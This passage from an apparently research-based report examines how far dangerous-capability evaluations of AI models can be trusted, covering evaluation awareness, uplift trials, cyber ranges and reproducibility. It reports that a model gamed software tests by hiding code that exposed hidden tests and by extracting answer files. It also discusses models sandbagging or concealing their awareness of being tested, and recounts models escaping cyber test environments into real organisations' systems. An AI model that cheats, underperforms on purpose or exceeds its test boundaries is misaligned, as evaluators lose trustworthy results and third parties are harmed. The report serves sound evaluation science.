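Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier measurements of this kind. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

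Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use, using 413 of the former and 333 of the latter. They selected up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. Each transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers it received.

The researchers summarised each model's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

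These figures depend partly on which model wrote the transcripts. All the judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, and which model wrote them explained 11.25% of the variance in scores for the real-use transcripts. The method also assumes that the judges answer honestly, but a model hiding its awareness could sandbag this test too. If the judges answer honestly, the results probably overstate how often models notice a test without being asked.

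A rate of evaluation awareness measured on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models from seven families, disputes that these benchmarks all measure the same thing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness caused by the test environment from awareness caused by the task. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic, but a request for help with a catastrophic attack may look like a test in any environment.

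Recognising a test affects a model's capability score only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other evaluations. Zvi adds that the technique reduced the awareness the model stated but had little effect on the awareness it left unstated. The experiment therefore could not rule out a larger effect. It also mainly measured the model's behaviour, so it does not show whether awareness lowers scores on dangerous capability tests. Li and colleagues did not measure an effect on scores either.

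The evidence on sandbagging is even more limited. Li and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can underperform strategically, but not how often they do so in real evaluations. None of these studies gives a sandbagging rate that a developer could use to correct a score. A developer can report that it looked for sandbagging and found none, but that finding is only as credible as the method's record of detecting cases that researchers planted.

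### Cheating, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also score too high by cheating, and recognising a test may encourage them to look for shortcuts. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. How evaluators score cheating can determine the result, as METR found in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks.

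METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR then calculated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
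|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, although the model and its attempts are the same in each row. Each treatment depends on an assumption that the data cannot support. Counting cheating as failure implies that the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may never have tried. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills that it did not use. Discarding the cheating attempts would be fair if they were a random sample, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

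METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Besides the cheating, the suite has too few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. The figures of 71 and 270 hours, and the top of the interval around the 11.3-hour figure, are therefore far outside the range that the suite can measure reliably.

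METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but it relies on the developer's own figures and on the assumption that this model did not depart from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

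When a model steals the answer to a coding task, the attempt is usually scored as a failure. That may be wrong for a cyber safety case, because stealing the answer takes some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Recording the attempt only as a failure would leave out evidence of the capability the case was meant to rule out.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

Fine-tuning can correct several causes of a low score at once. It can teach a model the expected format and remove refusals. It can counter sandbagging only where examples of good work exist. Outside evaluators usually need the developer's help to fine-tune a closed model. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used only simple techniques that work on any task, so their results don't show how much further fine-tuning would have raised the scores.

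Testing versions without safeguards addresses low scores caused by refusals, including hidden refusals that weaken an answer, but not low scores with other causes. A helpful-only model with poor tools or a small budget will still fail, and removing refusals does not guarantee that a model will try its hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, but cheating still made the result unusable.

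Reading transcripts is the best way to find crashes, misunderstood instructions and cheating. People cannot read every transcript of a large evaluation, so the International Network suggests scanning them with language models, after checking the scanners' results against human labels on a sample. Neither people nor scanners can find a motive that the model never writes down. METR regards it as a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. A clean transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if the developer has trained the model to produce one.

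Forecasts could estimate the gains from token budgets that evaluators cannot afford to test. In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50% at roughly 650 million tokens, and a developer could compare that figure with what an attacker might spend. AISI is developing such forecasting methods. It is also developing "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks.

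However, McFadyen and colleagues point out that limits on steps or time, or poor handling of long records, can make a curve appear to level off. A forecast based on tokens also leaves out other kinds of improvement. For example, no curve fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's first results on buffer overflows would have predicted its jump with the Naptime software. A developer can allow for such jumps in its safety margin, but it needs evidence from past improvements in elicitation to decide how much to allow.

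## Whether test results predict real-world harm

Even when evaluators elicit everything a model can do, they learn only how it performs in their test. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires developers to calibrate their evaluations so that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers can support the use of their results as such a proxy by documenting the test environment, including how varied it is and how it differs from the real world.

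That definition covers the model's behaviour, but harm also depends on the person using the model. A model may give a real user the same advice it gave the evaluators, and the user may still fail, for example by contaminating every flask. Documentation can describe the differences between a test and the real world, but it does not show how much they matter. Finding out requires testing the same models in a setting closer to the real task and comparing the results.

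### The steps from a score to an attack

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend measuring a model's help with information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. An argument that a high score on a biology test makes an attack more likely has to cover all of this, and the attacker as well:

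1. *Knowledge.* The model answers questions correctly.
2. *Planning.* Someone turns the answers into a plan that suits their own materials and equipment. They have to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers.
3. *Execution.* They carry out the plan by hand, keeping cells alive and samples clean.
4. *Recovery from failure.* When an experiment fails, they work out why and try again.
5. *Skill and resources.* They have the training, money, materials, workspace and time for all this, and the intention to do harm.

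A high score on a question set supports only the first step. A low score is reassuring only about people who would rely on the model for the knowledge it lacks, because a trained virologist could supply that knowledge themselves.

The same model can therefore matter more to some attackers than to others. According to Chan and colleagues, people working alone mainly gain information and troubleshooting advice, but their own skill still limits them. Organised groups can pool their skills and use the information. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more.

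Chan and colleagues also warn against comparing uplift figures from different studies. They cite a 2026 study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Participants in that study did all the tasks on a computer, whereas a laboratory trial also measures execution and recovery, so a smaller effect in a laboratory trial would not contradict the result.

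### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures troubleshooting advice. Its designers wanted to capture tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that virologists share in conversation but seldom write down. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and the designers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

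For the human baseline, virologists answered questions selected to match their own areas of expertise.

| Test-taker | Score | Rank among virologists on matched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94th percentile |

Scores have risen since. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also score well above the experts. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's Beam model scored 52% on the text-only questions in a revised version of the test, compared with 21.1% for experts.

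Experts score so low in their own field partly because of how the questions are scored. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶), while someone who is right 87% of the time would get about 43%. A model can therefore score twice as high as the experts with a much smaller advantage on each judgement.

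The answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that leading models identify that consensus better than individual experts do. It also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, so the key may become a less reliable standard as models improve.

One objection is that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point of needing expert advice. A laboratory trial can test that claim.

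### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Active Site's trial, whose results experts had tried to forecast, is the largest such test so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

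Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus commonly used in laboratories, and measuring RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The LLM group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

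The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who met the attendance criteria | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
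| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing how few people had finished. It pools the five tasks and allows for differences in their difficulty and in participants' skill. Under its assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that LLMs help with a task of this kind and a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The estimated 1.4-fold effect is for a single task. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gave a similar ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

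Other results also suggest some benefit. The LLM group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

### A high written score beside an inconclusive trial

The LLM group had access to o3, which outperformed 94% of virologists on the written test, and the researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on that test. Weaker models therefore can't explain the gap between the two results.

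The results are compatible because the written test and the laboratory study measure different things. On the written test, a model receives a clear question from an expert, sometimes with a good image. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the answer and act on it. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, errors that a beginner would find hard to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

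Together, the two results suggest that expert-level answers did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. They do not show that the models gave no help or that the written test is useless. Its scores may predict uplift much better for people who already know how to ask the questions, and the trial included no trained virologists. The trial also does not rule out danger from newer models.

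The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that could make it overstate or understate what attackers can do. Real attackers would have to find materials and equip a laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants. Participants also completed the tasks separately rather than as one project. On the other hand, attackers might work for longer than two months, study at home, get help from other people or use software built for laboratory work, none of which participants could do. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

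### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test assumes that the LLMs make no difference and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to them as the one observed. If this probability, called the *p*-value, is above a cut-off (usually 0.05), researchers cannot reject the assumption, but they have not confirmed it either. In this trial the *p*-value for the main outcome was 0.759.

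What we can conclude from a non-significant result depends on the trial's statistical power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

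If LLMs did double the odds, a trial like this would therefore miss it 64% of the time. If they had no effect, it would report no significant difference about 95% of the time. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after the non-significant result, still give the doubling a probability of

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof, as a safety case does. They set a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and test whether they can reject an effect that large in either direction. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between the two margins. A safety case only needs to rule out an increase in attackers' performance as large as the margin, because a decrease would not be a safety concern.

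Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit and set no such margin. If the margin had been a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have failed. From the counts in the table, the upper end of the 90% interval for the ratio is roughly

0.79 × exp(1.645 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76)) ≈ 2.3

By a standard approximation, if both groups' true success rate were 6.6%, researchers would need about 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate, and about 1,070 to rule out a 1.5-fold increase. With a task that half the control group completes, about 75 per group would be enough to rule out a 1.5-fold increase. A pilot study could help researchers find such a task, but results on an easier task may be less informative about a difficult attack.

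The result also depends on whether the margin is a ratio or an absolute difference. Righetti's threshold, for example, is an absolute difference: AI enables an additional 10% of graduates to make a virus. Here the LLM group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, and the upper end of the 90% interval is an increase of roughly five or six points. That interval rules out a ten-point increase but not a doubling of the success rate. Researchers have to justify the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose the one that gives the result they want.

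### The Beam trial

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that both cost and ethical constraints limit uplift studies. Developers have mostly run small studies or none. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, which had 8 to 10 people per group.

Reflection AI's 2026 trial of Beam was similar in size. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

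The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that one participant dominates the averages. It then writes that, because of the small sample and the outlier, the only possible conclusion is that neither model gives novice attackers "material bio uplift". That does not follow, because a small sample is a reason to draw no firm conclusion about uplift either way.

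The trial also had no group working without a model, so this design could not measure uplift however many people took part. It can measure whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3 does, which is relevant to Reflection AI's argument that releasing Beam adds little to the risk from models already available. But that comparison would not show that the existing level of help is harmless.

The sample is too small even to compare the models. Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero, and if the choice of model made no difference, at least two of those three would be in the Kimi K3 group half the time. No Beam user came close to 56 points, but zero out of ten is consistent with a true rate as high as 26%. For a claim about novices in general, the one high scorer may matter more than the median, because an attack needs only one capable person.

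Refusals may explain part of Beam's low average. Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the written tests of virology and human pathogens. If refusals lowered the Beam group's scores, the trial partly measured safeguards that anyone who downloads the model can try to remove.

To support Reflection AI's conclusion, a trial would need a control group without AI, a definition of "material" uplift set in advance, and more participants. For example, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 novices could write a workable plan with the model, evaluators would have to test 59 people and see none succeed. Reflection AI treats its trial as only one piece of evidence and says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

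### Trials with experts

Experts need less help with execution, so a model's advice may be more useful to them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two biology uplift trials, one on writing virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. In the virology trial, according to *RSP Evaluations*, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

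Published accounts of the card differ on the figures. One reports 33 participants, all biologists with PhD-level training, and average scores of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, a statistically significant difference. This account may describe a different trial or comparison from the one above. Both accounts point to substantial uplift on written plans, but no plan was judged fully viable.

The two measures in the virology trial should be read together, because a plan can earn two-thirds of the available points and still fail in the laboratory through one critical error. The score of 0.68 therefore overstates how close the participants came to a workable plan. But graders see a plan only once, while a trained biologist could find an error at the bench and correct it. The trial measures planning but not error correction, at which experts have the greatest advantage over the novices in Hong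 and colleagues' study. A laboratory trial with experienced participants would help show how much error correction matters.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the same conclusion depends mostly on evaluations run by people, in which the model did not supply expert-level ideas, strategic judgement or well-calibrated technical guidance. Without a control group, red-teaming of this kind does not show how much better experts did with the model than they would have alone.

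### Cyber ranges, defended networks and real systems

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out an attack itself, so there are fewer steps between a test result and harm. A model that completes every stage of an attack on a simulated network has already shown that it can plan and execute one, and recover from some failures.

Cyber ranges often have no defenders. On a defended network, staff and monitoring software look for intruders, isolate infected machines and cancel stolen passwords. A model that tries thousands of passwords may succeed on an undefended range but set off an alarm within minutes on a real network. Designers also make sure that a range can be solved, whereas a real network may have no usable way in. Both differences make a model look more dangerous than it is.

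Other differences between a test range and real networks can make a model look less dangerous than it would be in practice. A range has a fixed target, while a criminal can try thousands of organisations and attack the one with the weakest protection. Real networks also contain forgotten machines and careless users that a range's designer may not think to include. Evaluators could make ranges more realistic in some respects by adding monitoring software or live defenders and reporting when they detected the model. However, a low score on a heavily defended range would still be weak evidence of how the model would perform against the many organisations with poor defences.

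During cyber evaluations in 2026, models from more than one developer got beyond the intended test environment and into real organisations' systems. These systems were not built for a test, so the usual doubt about whether a simulation resembles the real world does not apply. The incidents contradict any claim that models of this generation cannot compromise a real network. A developer that had based such a claim on low scores on a cyber range would have to withdraw it and find out what the range failed to measure.

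The incidents do not provide a success rate, because people investigate the break-ins they notice and nobody has a reliable count of the systems that the models tried and failed to enter. The systems the models did enter are not a random sample either, and may be easier targets than a power grid or a bank. Test conditions also differ from ordinary use, since evaluators often give a model a large computing budget and fewer safeguards. A well-funded attacker might match those conditions more closely than a member of the public.

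The incidents also provided evidence about propensity that capability scores could not. Evaluators had used the ranges to test whether models could break into chosen systems, and the incidents showed that models might also break into others. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations.

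## Whether results can be reproduced

A regulator who doubts a developer's test result can ask someone to run the test again. If the second score differs from the first, the regulator has to find out whether chance, a change in the set-up or a mistake caused the difference.

The European Commission's Code of Practice defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results using the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that others can validate the results, reproduce them or improve on them. People also use the word more loosely, and it helps to separate four kinds of check:

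- *Rerun.* The same team repeats the test with the same set-up.
- *Reproduction.* Another team repeats it with the original team's code, data and settings.
- *Reimplementation.* Another team builds the test anew, with its own harness.
- *Reanalysis.* Someone takes the recorded answers and makes other reasonable choices about how to score, exclude or combine them, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

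The Code's definition covers reruns and reproductions. It treats repeating a test under varied conditions as a way to show internal validity.

A result can pass one check and fail another. A rerun would probably have given GPT-4 Turbo a similarly low score on buffer overflows, but a reimplementation with the Naptime software produced a higher one.

Under the Code, a developer can show reproducibility through successful peer review or independent reproduction, by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation, or by using public interfaces, technical standards and tools. Only independent reproduction requires anyone to run the test again, so a developer can meet the standard with a result that nobody else has obtained.

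### The reproduction rate

The reproduction rate is the share of attempted reproductions that match the original result within a stated tolerance. It depends heavily on the tolerance, which studies people attempt, and whether they count studies they could not run.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examines 85 articles that reported experiments with language models at two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete, working code and data. On closer inspection, only five were fit for reproduction.

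The team ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. It then calculated a 95% interval from its own results and counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell within that interval.

| What the study tested | Original figures reproduced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code into other programming languages | 0 of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None | Not reproduced |
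| Writing text-matching patterns (regular expressions) | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Detecting security vulnerabilities | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Extracting data from software logs | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

Some of the failures were large. The translation study had reported a 79.9% success rate for code written in Python, but the new runs gave an interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. In the summarising study, one prompting method still helped slightly with Java but now did worse than the baseline in the other two languages. In the study of text-matching patterns, the same trends appeared even where the figures did not match, so its count understates how well it was reproduced.

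Judging a match by the spread of the new runs makes unstable results more likely to count as reproduced. In the vulnerability study, an original figure of 75.2% counted as reproduced because the new runs ranged from 50% to 82%. In the log study, an original score of 0.881 counted as a failure even though the median new score was 0.900. A fixed tolerance of two percentage points around the median would reverse both verdicts. A regulator should probably base the tolerance on how large a difference would change its decision.

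Angermeir and colleagues took articles from the second conference only if they carried a badge for sharing their materials, which should have raised the reproduction rate. Other factors probably lowered it. The team did not ask the original researchers for help, to keep the attempts independent. They also had to guess the exact model version for several studies, and some of the original models were no longer available. Some attempts may therefore have failed because the model had changed, not because the original result was wrong.

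The question of what to do with studies that nobody could run has an even larger effect:

| Studies counted | Fully reproduced | Upper end of 95% interval | At least partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five that were fit for reproduction | 0 of 5 | 52% | 40% |
| The 18 that had seemed complete | 0 of 18 | 19% | 11% |
| All 69 that used OpenAI's models | 0 of 69 | 5% | 3% |

The 52% figure is the upper end of an exact two-sided interval. If the true rate of full reproduction were *p*, the chance of five failures in five attempts would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which equals 2.5% when *p* is about 0.52. Five failures are therefore compatible with a field in which half the results would reproduce. This calculation assumes that the five resemble a random sample of the studies that could be run.

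The row for all 69 studies shows how often an outsider could confirm a result from what its authors provided. That is a reasonable measure for a regulator that places the burden of proof on developers. A better measure of how often the results are true would leave out the studies that could not be rerun, since missing code does not make a result false.

Some of the articles had a badge that peer reviewers award for complete and reusable materials. About a year later, half of these articles no longer met the badge's requirements. This is a reason to be cautious about the Code's acceptance of peer review as a sign of reproducibility.

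### How much a score varies between runs

Even an unchanged set-up can give very different scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, which tests how well models use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) of 5.4 percentage points. The researchers were introducing a rival benchmark and had an interest in finding faults, but that could hardly account for a spread this wide.

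The 18.9-point gap between the best and worst runs depends partly on the number of runs, because a larger set of runs tends to include more extreme scores. With the same standard deviation, five runs would typically span about 12.5 points.

Chance on individual tasks can explain most of this variation, but only if very few tasks had a predictable outcome. If the model had an independent 69.4% chance on every task, the standard deviation would be

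√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

Any task that the model always passed or always failed would lower this figure. The observed 5.4 points is slightly higher. With only 23 runs, the difference could be due to chance, or something such as a slow server could have raised or lowered the scores of whole runs.

If a developer had set a capability threshold of 70% on this test, a single run would score below it a little more than half the time. If the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below the threshold about nine times in ten.

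Princeton researchers found similar instability in more capable models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft American guidance on benchmarks, summarises their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which covered more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents frequently got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make them fail, which is a particular problem for reimplementations. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally, so evaluators can't assume that newer models need fewer reruns. The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks.

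They also point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. Unpredictable failure is worse for a business that wants a dependable assistant. It is also more worrying in a dangerous capability evaluation, because an attacker can try again. For example, two models might each score 40% on a set of cyber tasks, one by always solving the same 40% of tasks and the other by having an independent 40% chance on every task. With five attempts per task, the first model still solves 40%, while the second solves 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A report that gives only the average score would make the two look equally dangerous.

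Five runs are too few to find rare successes reliably. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task, all five attempts will fail 77% of the time.

### Why the same test gives different results

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities they assign to the possible tokens. Evaluators can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model picks the most likely token every time. Even then, identical requests may get different answers. One reason is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may depend on the server's hardware and on what else it is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks. In a long task, a different token early on may lead the model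 to follow a different plan.

Outside evaluators cannot control a company's servers and may not know whether the model has changed. Angermeir and colleagues quote OpenAI's assurance that it does not make changes that affect the outputs of a fixed model version, but note that nobody has clearly shown how well this holds in practice.

Automated graders add their own variation. In each LiveMCPBench run, a language model writes new marking criteria for every task and then applies them, so it may judge the same work by different standards in different runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues reran the whole test each time, so their 5.4 points combine variation in the model with variation in the grader. To separate the two, they would have had to grade the same recorded answers repeatedly.

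Replacing a grader can shift nearly all scores in the same direction. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) rebuilt three benchmarks of mental-health advice in a common framework. On one, most scores came within 0.05 of the originals. On another, scores were nearly identical with the original grader and models, but some moved by more than 1.0 with newer or substitute models. The team couldn't fully reproduce the third because the companies behind its graders had withdrawn them. Newer graders from the same model families gave the same answers lower marks on nearly every measure. The drop was largest for qualities such as empathy and smaller for safety.

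If a developer compares a new model with a safe reference model but grades the new one more strictly, the new model could look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. The developer can avoid this by regrading the reference model's stored answers with the new grader. A change of grader may affect comparisons between models less than it affects absolute scores, since most models ranked in a similar order under the three benchmarks' grading schemes in Sprigler and colleagues' study. But whether a model crosses a fixed capability threshold depends on its absolute score.

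A model can become unavailable within months of a test. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, using one commercial hosting service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August the service had withdrawn four of them. People may still be able to run downloaded copies of open models elsewhere, though on different servers. If a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders usually have no copy to test. The company can keep one, so outsiders may be able to check an old result only if the company is willing to help.

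### One model, two harnesses

The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much a harness can change a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how efficiently the model completes unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, compared with people.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue using earlier work.

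| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap is 35.9 points when both use max effort and 45.1 points when both use high. ARC Prize lists one score for each combination, so the table doesn't show how much a rerun would differ. But the Provider Adapter scored far higher at all six levels, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

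The harness also changes what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort. Effort seems to matter greatly with the Standard harness, where scores span 45 points, but much less with the Provider Adapter, where they span only about three.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already described the likely cause. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out each game again. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

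People can mistake a change of harness for progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but about 40% of the apparent gain in percentage points came from changing the harness.

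Both of Astra's scores could be reproducible, because each describes the model in a particular harness. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability should rest on tests with the best harness an attacker could use, and OpenAI offers the features behind the higher scores to paying developers. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but a model breaking into a network also needs to remember what it has tried, so a harness that discards its reasoning could hide a similar amount of ability.

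### Whether a conclusion survives a reanalysis

Evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same recorded answers. In an extreme case, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on which of three ways it treated the model's cheating. Sarkar found that much less obvious choices can also change a result.

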